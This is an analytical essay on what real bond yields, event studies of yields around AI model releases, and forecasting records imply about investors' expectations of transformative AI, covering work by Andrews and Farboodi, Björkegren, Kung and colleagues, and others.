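A third objection is that growth may change what money can buy. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Nicholas Decker gives the example of television, which became both cheaper and much better. The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar matters less as people get richer. That holds if AI mostly makes existing goods more plentiful, but a future dollar may matter more if AI mostly creates things that nobody can buy today. A sixty-year-old who expects AI to produce a treatment for aging in 2036 should save as much as possible for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. They accept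 that the link could also break if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbors', because growth that lifts everyone equally would not make them feel richer.

Neither exception removes the effect of extinction risk. Low yields would still be evidence that investors don't expect AI to kill them.

Finally, uncertainty itself makes people save. If growth varies randomly, the Ramsey rule gains a term:

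real interest rate = impatience + aversion × growth − ½ × aversion² × variance of growth

The last term is normally tiny. If growth typically strays two percentage points from its average, the term lowers the rate by 0.02 points at an aversion of 1. AI could make the term much larger, because AI might make people rich but might also take their jobs.

A 10% chance of the boom raises the ten-year bond's yield from 3% to 3.8%. If buyers also see a 23% chance that AI will leave them a quarter poorer than they would otherwise have been, the yield goes back to 3%, and an observer would conclude that they expected nothing unusual. At an aversion of 2, a 12% chance of that loss is enough to cancel the boom's effect. With a 50% chance of the boom, the yield would be above normal even if buyers expected the loss in every other case. Fear of losing out can therefore hide a modest chance of transformation,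 but it can't hide a likely one unless the feared loss is much greater than a quarter.

### Real yields since 2015

For most of the past decade, real yields were low enough to explain without AI. In November 2018, the US Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 1.109%, the highest since 2010, according to investingLive's *Results of the 10-year TIPS reopening*. In 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, investors were lending to the government at lower real yields.

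Yields then fell below zero during the pandemic. In the autumn of 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%, so buyers accepted a guaranteed loss after inflation if they held it until the 2070s. That December the US Treasury sold five-year TIPS at −1.508%, according to Tipswatch's *5-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.433% to solid demand* (2025). Those buyers agreed to lose about 1.5% a year after inflation over a period that included ChatGPT's release and the AI boom that followed. AI had not made the whole population much richer by the time the bonds fell due, so the buyers weren't wrong about the economy.

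| Date | US bond | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Ten-year | 1.11% |
| December 2021 | Five-year | −1.51% |
| March 2022 | Ten-year | Below −1% |
| End of 2022 | Ten-year | 1.6% |
| Start of 2026 | Ten-year | 1.94% |
| 27 February 2026 | Ten-year | 1.72% |
| 23 July 2026 | Ten-year | 2.44% |
| 20 August 2026 | Thirty-year | 2.97% |
| 17 September 2026 | Ten-year | 2.65% |
| 2 December 2026 | Ten-year | 2.91% |

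The ten-year yield rose most in 2022, by more than 2.5 percentage points. Chow and colleagues attributed that year's rise to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and the Federal Reserve's response. ChatGPT was released on 30 November, too late to explain much of the rise. In 2025, when AI laboratories released a series of stronger models, the ten-year real yield fell by about 0.3 percentage points.

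### Why yields rose in 2026

Long-term interest rates have risen about one percentage point since January 2026, the first rise that could plausibly be due in part to AI. July's real yield was the highest at a ten-year TIPS auction since October 2008, according to Enna's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026). August's real yield was the highest at a thirty-year TIPS auction since October 2001, though the Treasury did not sell these bonds in some of the years between, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

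AI can push up yields even if no one expects it to transform the economy, because companies are borrowing to build data centers. In August, Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported that real yields across major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin cited a Meta bond of about $27 billion and said such borrowing was probably already raising rates. The borrowing shows that companies expect good returns from data centers over the next few years, as Wachter and Wachter had inferred from the spending itself, but it is much weaker evidence of whether households expect to be rich in 2036.

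Inflation and war explain more of the rise in real yields than expectations about AI do. Real yields jumped after President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025 and again when the war between the United States and Iran began, according to Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026). David Enna of Tipswatch attributes most of the 2026 rise to the inflation shock. On the day of the July auction, he saw a comparable bond's yield rise from 2.38% to 2.41% as tension in the Middle East grew.

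Inflation should affect real yields only indirectly, because TIPS protect their owners from it. The indirect effect comes through the Federal Reserve, which raises short-term rates to bring inflation down. In September 2026 the Fed raised rates for the first time since 2023, after inflation had reached 3.4% in August, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高，政府及企业借贷规模快速扩张引关注* (2026). A long-term yield combines the short-term rates that investors expect over the bond's life with a term premium, the extra return they want for tying up their money for years, and an inflation shock can raise both.

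Government deficits raise yields the same way corporate borrowing does, because buyers want a higher return for holding the extra bonds. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING named inflation and deficits as the main causes of the recent rise in long-term yields. By then the ten-year yield, not adjusted for inflation, had reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002. ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly because of growth expectations rather than AI companies' debt.

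The bonds' different lengths provide a rough check on these explanations. Between the end of March and the late summer, the ten-year real yield rose by more than 0.4 points, while the thirty-year yield rose by about 0.2. Worry about decades of government debt would normally raise the thirty-year yield at least as much as the ten-year. The pattern fits causes that investors expect to fade within ten years, such as the inflation shock and the Fed's reaction to it. It also fits a belief that transformative AI might come soon, because a chance of a boom in the next few years affects the ten-year yield about three times as much as the thirty-year yield.

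The autumn's fall in AI shares is more informative. If hopes for AI had caused most of the rise in yields, yields should have fallen when those hopes faded. If AI companies' borrowing had caused most of the rise, yields should have fallen when investors began to fear a pause in data-center construction. The main chip index lost about a third of its value between June and early December, mostly in October and November, but the ten-year real yield rose from 2.65% in mid-September to 2.91% on 2 December.

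Investors weren't necessarily giving up on AI in those months, because much of the bad news concerned politics, debt and Nvidia's management. Higher yields may also have helped bring the shares down. Comparing two dates isn't enough to separate these effects. Still, the rise in yields is more consistent with inflation, which had reached 3.8% by late November, than with anything to do with AI.

### The chance implied by a yield of 2.91%

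By the bond example's arithmetic, the 0.97-point rise in 2026 implies that investors now see about a 12% chance of the boom, assuming they saw none in January and nothing but AI has changed since. If AI accounts for only a fifth of the rise, as ING estimates, the chance is about 2.5%.

Both numbers depend on an estimate of what the yield would have been without AI. An error of half a percentage point in that estimate changes the implied chance by more than six percentage points, and economists rarely agree on the normal real rate that closely. At an aversion of 1, the yield would also have risen by the same amount if everyone had come to expect growth of 3% a year instead of 2%, with no chance of a boom. Halperin made a similar point in March, when the thirty-year real yield was 2.75%. He thought that growth of 5% a year, which would be very high by American standards, would be hard to detect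 in interest rates, and that yields were evidence only against growth of 10% or 30% in the near future.

The line that Chow and colleagues fitted to past yields and growth leads to a similar conclusion. Extended to a yield of 2.91%, it predicts American growth of about 4% a year over the next decade, which would be remarkable but still far short of their definition of transformative AI.

Higher probabilities of a boom would be much easier to detect. If investors gave it a 50% chance, the ten-year real yield in the example would be 7.7%, nearly five points above its level in December 2026. A wrong estimate of the normal rate could not explain a gap that large. A 50% chance would be consistent with the actual yield only under something closer to Maresca's second model, in which the people who buy the bonds expect the boom but expect to gain nothing from it.

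## How bond yields moved when AI models were released

As with share prices, the change in bond yields around AI news is easier to interpret than their level. Yields also depend on government deficits, the Federal Reserve's plans and the economy's prospects apart from AI, but these usually change little between three weeks before a model's release and three weeks after. Subtracting the earlier yield from the later one therefore removes most of their effect.

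Other news in the weeks around a model release also moves yields. It pushes them up around some releases and down around others, so averaging over many releases removes much of its effect. If yields typically move about 0.06 percentage points a day in a random direction, the moves add up to about 0.33 points over 30 trading days (0.06 × √30), which would hide the effect of almost any single model. If the other news is unrelated from one release to the next, its average effect over 30 releases is about 0.06 points (0.33 ÷ √30).

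A release that investors fully expected doesn't move bond yields, so even a perfect study could show only whether new models make investors think transformative AI is more likely, not how likely they think it is.

### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi have applied this method to bonds since July 2025. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 31 models released by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on the same day in March 2023, so there are 30 release dates. They chose these four labs because the labs' models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers.

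They used yields on ordinary Treasury bonds due in one to thirty years and on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) due in two to twenty. For each release, they tracked yields from 30 trading days before to 30 trading days after, about six weeks on each side. The window starts before the release because some outsiders get access to a model early. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

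On average, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities around AI model releases (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). TIPS yields fell too. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and yields were still lower about six weeks after it.

Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and some are only days apart, so a simple average would count the same fall in yields several times. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression:

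change in yield on a given day = sum of the effects of all nearby releases + other news

The regression lets a release's effect on yields vary with the number of trading days before or after it. Friday 14 November 2025, for example, came two trading days after GPT-5.1, one before xAI's Grok 4.1, two before Google's Gemini 3 and 18 before GPT-5.2. The regression treats that day's change in yields as the sum of those four effects plus whatever else happened. Adding up the estimated effects across the window gives the total change around a typical release. This works fully only if every release has the same effect. Andrews and Farboodi don't believe that, but they think an imperfect correction for overlapping releases is better than none.

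### Good news and bad news about AI progress

A new model can show that AI is advancing faster or slower than people expected. To tell these cases apart, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

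Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast date closer. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Over the shorter window, releases that brought the date closer by more also tended to have larger falls in ten-year TIPS yields, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would mean that both rankings put the releases in the same order). Over the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22.

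Yields didn't rise after bad news about AI, as they should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13. But that forecast was above 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first year of the sample.

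The labels are also not fully independent. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 came out a day apart, so the forecast changes assigned to them are almost the same.

### Whether luck could explain the fall

Andrews and Farboodi used two checks on whether their results could be due to chance. One was a permutation test, in which they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real release dates, and ran the regression on each set. If few random sets produce a fall in yields as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that laboratories pick their release dates more or less at random within a year, which could be wrong if one laboratory's release prompts others to release sooner.

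A time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days, so any clusters of releases stay intact. The test requires many months of yields after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi dropped eight dates and used the remaining 22.

The table gives the p-values, which are the chance of a move at least this large, in either direction, if releases had no effect. They allow for the number of bonds tested. Economists usually want a p-value below 0.05.

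| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time shift, 15 days each side | Time shift, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Forecast date moved closer | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Forecast date moved away | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The evidence for the good-news releases is fairly strong over the shorter window. The evidence that yields stay lower for six weeks is weaker, since only one of the four tests over the longer window passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Weaker results are expected there, because a window twice as long contains about 1.4 times as much noise.

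### Why a fall is surprising

The Ramsey rule implies that releasing a model that brings transformative AI closer should raise yields, but yields fell around such releases. Andrews told MIT Sloan, in *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, that he had thought any effect would probably be a rise in growth expectations, and that he found the decline "very, very surprising".

Borrowing for data centers should also push yields up, and De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect that borrowing to be large and persistent. According to a Reuters column, the Institute of International Finance expects a successful AI boom to raise the neutral real interest rate, the rate at which saving and investment balance. A good model should strengthen the case for building more data centers, so by this argument too, yields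 should have risen rather than fallen.

### What the fall means in the simplest model

Andrews and Farboodi translated the fall into beliefs using forward yields, the rates that investors can lock in today for lending that starts years from now. They assumed that AI affects growth only from the tenth year on. Under further simplifying assumptions, the forward yield is approximately:

forward yield = impatience + yearly chance of an extreme outcome + aversion × growth − ½ × aversion² × years × variance of growth

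An extreme outcome is either human extinction or wealth so great that money stops mattering. Bonds are worthless to their owners in both cases, so we can't tell from bond prices which one investors expect. "Years" is the time after the tenth year, and the variance measures how unsure investors are about long-run growth.

Lower expected growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, reduces all forward yields by the same amount. Greater uncertainty about growth reduces distant forward yields more than near ones, because uncertainty about the growth rate compounds over time. Around the 30 model releases, forward yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) fell by 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. The fall was nearly the same at every horizon, so greater uncertainty explains very little of it.

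If a smaller chance of an extreme outcome explains the whole 0.098-point fall in yields, the annual chance fell by 0.098 points with each release. If lower growth explains all of it and risk aversion is 2, expected annual growth fell by 0.049 points. Smaller declines in both would fit equally well.

Long-term Treasuries gained more than TIPS, which suggests that a change in the perceived chance of an extreme outcome can't fully explain the fall in yields. If only that chance had changed, an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS due in the same year would have risen in price by the same percentage, because neither is worth anything after an extreme outcome. Investors may have lowered their forecasts of distant inflation, as they would if they expected AI to make goods cheaper.

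The estimate for each release is small, but over 30 releases they would add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. For the chance to fall that far, investors would have needed to put it at 2.93% or more to begin with. That is about as high as the yearly chances in the Cotra forecast, but the level of yields in January 2023 suggested that investors did not share that forecast.

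If each of thirty releases had lowered yields by a tenth of a point, the total fall would have been three points, but the ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 1.94% at the start of 2026. For both to be true, inflation, deficits and other news would have had to push yields up by roughly as much as the releases pushed them down. That is possible, since the estimates compare releases with other dates and investors may have become more hopeful about AI between releases. A simpler explanation may be that each release moved yields less than estimated.

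### How the estimate changed between versions

The estimate has moved a good deal as Andrews and Farboodi revised their work:

| Version | Release dates used | Laboratories | Days on each side | Implied fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15 | Five, including DeepSeek | 15 | 0.132 points |
| September 2025 | 15 | Five, including DeepSeek | 15 | 0.208 points |
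| July 2026 | 30 | Four, without DeepSeek | 30 | 0.098 points |

The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covered only 2023 and 2024, partly to avoid the tariffs and other changes in American economic policy that began in 2025. It reported that bond yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points around AI model releases. In September, Andrews and Farboodi explained that an earlier version had mistakenly calculated the implied beliefs from a longer sample. They also split the sample and found that yields fell more in 2023 than in the full sample, and that the 2024 fall was no longer statistically significant by the end of the window.

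More data accounts for only part of the later drop from 0.208 to 0.098. The 2025 figure uses forward yields five to ten years ahead on ordinary Treasuries, while the 2026 figure uses yields eleven to twenty years ahead on TIPS. Some release dates also changed. The earlier list dates OpenAI's o1 to December 2024, when the full model came out, and the later list uses the September preview. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but its size is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

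The revisions also made the Metaculus forecasts, originally a side check, central to the argument. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found that the forecast arrival date for a weaker form of general AI moved closer around releases, while the date for a more demanding form did not clearly move. The 2026 version sorts releases by the forecasts for the more demanding form.

### Lower hopes for growth

Taken literally, the simple model implies that investors expect the typical person to consume less when they hear of faster AI progress. Maryam Farboodi told MIT Sloan that people might expect AI to displace workers and increase inequality, which would hold back total consumption, but she said the study had no specific evidence for this.

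It is harder to explain the result as a fall in the chance investors gave to an extreme outcome, because faster progress would normally make both extinction and boundless wealth seem nearer. Investors could have concluded from each new model that AI was more useful and less dangerous than they had thought, but the yields don't show whether they did.

### Gains that go to the rich

In Maresca's model, where buyers of safe bonds don't share in AI's gains, faster growth goes with lower yields. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, yields fall slightly at every maturity. Ordinary Treasury yields behaved similarly around the good-news releases, falling by about the same amount at all maturities.

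Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, works out how extra saving by the rich can lower rates without making workers poorer. In this model, a data center does work that people used to do, and its owners, who value wealth for its own sake, receive the income. In the long run, the model gives:

interest rate = impatience ÷ (1 + strength of the saving motive × wealth)

If impatience is 4% and the saving motive times wealth equals 1, the interest rate is 2%. If AI then increases the owners' wealth by half, the rate falls to 1.6%. Wages rise because companies also install more ordinary equipment for workers to use, but workers get a smaller share of total income.

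In the first version, from January 2026, Caballero emphasized the extra saving. The July revision adds that interest rates first rise, because companies need funds to build data centers, and fall only after enough has been built. If investors expected this, yields on short-term bonds should rise on good AI news, and yields on long-term bonds might fall.

The data don't fit that sequence, because real yields around the good-news releases fell most on the shortest TIPS in the study, which come due in two years. The savings argument could still be right about where interest rates will settle in the 2040s, but it explains the falls around releases poorly unless investors think the building phase is nearly over.

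### A safer government budget

Treasury yields also depend on how much investors trust the government to repay its debt without high inflation. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that good news about AI makes Treasuries safer, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for ten years, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion on programs such as pensions and health care. Faster growth would have the opposite effect.

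They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. If investors took all of this into account, Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 points. A note to the article puts the fall at about one point.

The budget explanation requires only small changes in beliefs. Kung, Lustig and Paron looked at 17 releases and found that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. By their 0.7-point figure, a release would have to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 points a year to cause that fall, or about 0.2 points in total over the 17 releases. The simple model requires a much larger change in beliefs, toward pessimism. The budget explanation also fits the fact that ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, because more than a third of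 the fall in yields would come from lower expected inflation.

Andrews and Farboodi looked at other prices for signs that investors thought the US government less likely to default. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around model releases, but it hardly moved. Treasury yields should also have fallen more than company bond yields, because company bondholders don't benefit directly from a healthier federal budget. Instead, company yields fell along with Treasury yields around the good-news releases, and the gap between them did not widen.

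Neither test is decisive. Kung, Lustig and Paron expect most of the effect to come through inflation and the term premium, which default insurance doesn't cover. AI news may also make the companies safer, which would hide a gain for the government.

The three economists say the main political risk is that Congress might spend the extra revenue on tax cuts, as it did with the budget surpluses of the late 1990s. They also expect the government to run deficits, before interest, worth $12.5 trillion in today's money over the next thirty years, so in their valuation the whole value of the debt comes from what investors assume will happen after 2055.

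### Open models and the average effect

The four laboratories in the 2026 study mostly keep their models' weights secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added models that anyone can download, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Its sample has 23 open and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Yields fell around the closed releases, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose around the open ones.

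| Thirty-year bond | Change 15 trading days after a closed release | Change 15 trading days after an open release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −0.13 to −0.18 points | +0.11 to +0.15 points | 0.27 to 0.30 points |
| TIPS | −0.07 to −0.10 points | +0.07 to +0.09 points | 0.15 to 0.18 points |

Across all 47 models, the effect is close to zero and statistically insignificant. This resolves the puzzle of the implausibly large totals, since investors need not have become steadily gloomier about growth or less worried about extinction. It also means that the 2026 study's result describes the effect of closed models from leading laboratories, not of AI progress in general.

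Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to explain why faster progress in open models would raise yields and faster progress in closed ones would lower them. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more companies to invest in AI and borrow to do so, whereas large technology companies can use their own funds. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains more widely or to be more dangerous, and either belief would raise yields under the Ramsey rule. If investors expect wide gains from open models and narrow gains from closed ones, that would fit the idea that yields fall when bond buyers don't expect to share in AI's profits.

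In Björkegren's tests using medians and random dates, most of the rise in yields around open releases was within the range that chance would produce. The fall around closed releases and the gap between the two groups held up better. The average for open and closed releases combined gives a minor open model from Google the same weight as GPT-4. Weighting models by importance would probably bring that average closer to the result for closed models, because open models tended to trail the best closed ones.

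Björkegren also split the releases by the models' scores, their distance from the best model at the time and the change in the Metaculus forecast, and found no consistent differences. The lack of a difference by forecast change conflicts with the good-news pattern in the 2026 study. Mixing open and closed models may have hidden the pattern, because it was weaker, though still present, when the 2026 study added models from Meta and DeepSeek. But a result that depends on which laboratories a researcher includes is not yet a reliable guide to what bond investors believe.

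### Few events and many other causes

The 30 releases provide fewer than 30 separate tests because some came close together. Counting releases no more than a week apart as one leaves 23. The longer windows also overlap. Each covers 61 trading days, for a total of 1,830 in a period with fewer than 800 trading days, so the average day falls inside more than two windows, and in 2025 nearly four. Few days outside the windows are left for comparison, and the regression separates the effects of neighboring releases mostly by assuming that those effects are alike.

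Clusters of releases can also coincide with large moves unrelated to AI. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 5% in mid-October 2023 to below 4% at the end of December, mainly because investors came to expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates. Three of the six release dates in 2023 fell in this period, on 3 November, 21 November and 6 December. Randomly drawn dates would rarely put three releases in the same two months, so the permutation test understates how likely this coincidence was. The time-shift test keeps the cluster together, which may be one reason its p-values are higher.

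The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 also sent yields down sharply, four days before GPT-4 and Claude came out. Andrews and Farboodi reran the regression, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around the good-news releases each time, but leaving out some sets of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant.

They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, and compared release dates with those of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, jobs reports and Treasury auctions. The fall in yields after good news remained significant for long-term bonds. These checks make it unlikely that scheduled economic news produced the pattern, but they can't rule out unscheduled events that happened near a few important releases.

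Yields began to fall two to three weeks before the release, when few outsiders could have tested the model, which makes it harder to attribute the fall to the models. Björkegren notes that betting odds on GPT-5's release date began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before it came out. Rumors about a model's quality can start much earlier, so leaks may still explain the early fall. But an unrelated cause could also have been pushing yields down.

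Other market data gave little evidence that the releases brought much news. In their September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi measured how far yields moved in either direction and found that the moves around releases were no larger than usual. They had expected larger moves with no consistent direction. The 2026 version found nothing unusual in Treasury trading volumes and little in the prices of the S&P 500 or Nvidia. It is more likely that part of the fall in yields was chance than that bond traders understood something about AI that Nvidia's shareholders missed.

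Models released after July 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, will be a better test because Andrews and Farboodi had already published their method and so could not have adjusted it, even unintentionally, to fit the results.

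## Markets compared with other forecasters, and why price errors can last

Bond yields and share prices are only indirect evidence of what investors believed about AI. Researchers, forecasters and company leaders stated their beliefs outright, so investors can be judged against them. Most of them also expected too little AI progress.

### Forecasts scored against 18 months of progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. Several came from LEAP, a forecasting panel whose members include AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). The superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. The experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic,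 but only slightly. Todd found that allowing six to eighteen months for what these leaders expected within six would have worked well.

The last row below adds the brokers' forecast of spending by the largest cloud companies. FrontierMath is a test of very hard math problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open math problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
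| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
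| Brokers' analysts, autumn 2025 | Hyperscalers spend $465 billion in 2026 | About $800 billion, by the August 2026 estimate |

The analysts did no worse than people who thought about AI full time. Actual spending and revenue were both about 70% above the forecasts in the last two rows, even though *AI 2027* was an especially aggressive scenario. Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70–90% of that scenario's pace, so *AI 2027* slightly overestimated the speed of AI progress and greatly underestimated revenue.

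AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the progress in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread low test scores. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% may be only a few steps from 90%. Analysts who expected Nvidia's growth to slow made a mistake much like his first.

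Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and they were right. Bond yields depend mainly on the whole economy, so bond investors agreed with the forecasters on this question and also did well.

Todd's scores cover a single period in which AI sped up, which makes any optimist look good. Company leaders' forecasts about robotaxis in 2019 would have scored badly. Most of the forecasts Todd scored were also too low for the same reason, a faster trend, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there are forecasts.

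### The Metaculus tournament

Forecasts by Metaculus users provide a check from an earlier period. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the site, with prize money and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

Each forecast gave probabilities across a range of possible values. If forecasters are unbiased, about one result in ten should land in each tenth of the probability distribution. Prieto found no bias over all 69 questions combined, but only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market values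 of technology companies and the technology sector's weight in the S&P 500, though that could have been chance.

The forecasts were not very accurate. Their average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and about three in ten forecasts scored below that. A smaller round in 2019 and 2020, which drew on top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

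Some of the questions had little to do with AI. One kind was about the world's top 500 supercomputers, and several of the fastest had no GPUs. Other questions were about the number of new papers, which may have depended on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so the tournament can't show how well Metaculus users forecast AI progress during the boom.

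Together, the two records suggest that forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores since at least 2019 but began to underestimate its revenue only later. Before 2023, an investor who assumed that better scores would quickly bring in revenue would have been too optimistic.

### Prices and forecasts answer different questions

By autumn 2023, Metaculus users put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%, according to Andrews and Farboodi. In Chow and colleagues' model, that high a chance of transformative AI would push long-term real interest rates far above any seen in bond yields. But Metaculus users and bond investors did not necessarily disagree, because an AI system could pass every test in a Metaculus question without pushing world growth above 30% a year, and investors in government bonds care about growth.

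Even when investors and forecasters are both considering transformative AI, prices may be too imprecise to show whether they agree. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity, gave a median estimate of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. That belief would raise the thirty-year rate by no more than the error Chow and colleagues found in their model without AI. Bond buyers in January 2023 could therefore have shared the Future Fund's estimate without anyone being able to tell from yields.

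Prices also differ from forecasts because a price depends on the average of the possible outcomes, while a forecast may be a median. The investor described earlier, who in 2019 saw a one-in-five chance of $130 billion in Nvidia revenue and otherwise expected $18 billion, would give a median forecast of $18 billion but pay a share price based on the average, about $40 billion. When a boom is possible but unlikely, a survey that reports medians will therefore look more cautious than a share price, even if the same people produce both. *AI 2027* gives the outcome its authors considered most likely, which can differ from both the median and the average.

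Unlike survey answers, prices include risk premiums. But investors have a stronger reason to be careful, because they lose money when they are wrong, while a Metaculus user loses some points and perhaps a prize. Chow and colleagues pointed to this difference in incentives when they argued for market prices over forecasting sites.

### Why traders leave errors in place

Traders who know better should correct prices that are badly wrong about AI, but the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that this can never work perfectly. Research costs money, and nobody would pay for it if prices already reflected everything it could reveal. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough to reward the people who study them. A fund with $1 billion that spends $10 million a year on research must gain 1% a year from pricing errors to cover that cost.

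The cost of information explains small price errors better than large ones. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper for anyone to read, and Nvidia was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so that cost can't have been the obstacle. Few investors knew whose judgment to trust. In 2016 even Karnofsky warned against relying on the advisers who now look right.

AI may be making research cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a founder who said his AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder told him that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them both, but acknowledges that the second result could be luck. The Kalshi gain started from $35 in a market that was obscure until recently. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument suggests that price errors should be largest in small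 markets, because a big fund can't earn enough there to make the effort worthwhile.

Traders who have found an error face other obstacles, which economists call limits to arbitrage. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave the standard account in 1997. Most professional traders manage other people's money. If the error grows, their clients see a loss and may withdraw money, and their banks may ask for cash. The traders then have to close the position just when it has become most attractive.

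For example, suppose a trader expected AI to make everyone richer and so bet against ten-year inflation-linked Treasuries in November 2018, when their real yield was 1.11%. By March 2022 the yield had fallen below −1%. A fall that size raises the price of such a bond by about 23%, so the trader would have lost that much. By the end of 2022 the yield was 1.6%, and the trader would have been slightly ahead after four years because of inflation and the Federal Reserve.

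Bets on a distant event also earn little per year. If the twenty-year real yield is three percentage points too low and the error disappears in one year, betting against the bond earns about 44%. If the error takes fifteen years to disappear, the same gain comes to 2.5% a year, and the trader could probably have done better in an index fund.

The bet may also pay off when money is worth little to the investor. Nobody could collect after extinction, and in the boom used earlier to price a ten-year bond, a dollar is worth about a quarter as much as in the ordinary world. This matters less if prices move before the event. Chow and colleagues argue that anyone who declines the bet for fear of extinction must believe that extinction would come almost overnight, before other investors noticed.

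Limits to arbitrage mainly affect investors who borrow or bet against an asset. An investor who thought Nvidia was too cheap in 2019 could buy the shares with their own money and wait, and no bank could have forced a sale. These limits are therefore a reasonable explanation for long-term yields that are too low, but a poor one for a chip share that was too cheap. Nvidia was too cheap because too few people with enough money expected the boom, or because they considered it only a small possibility.

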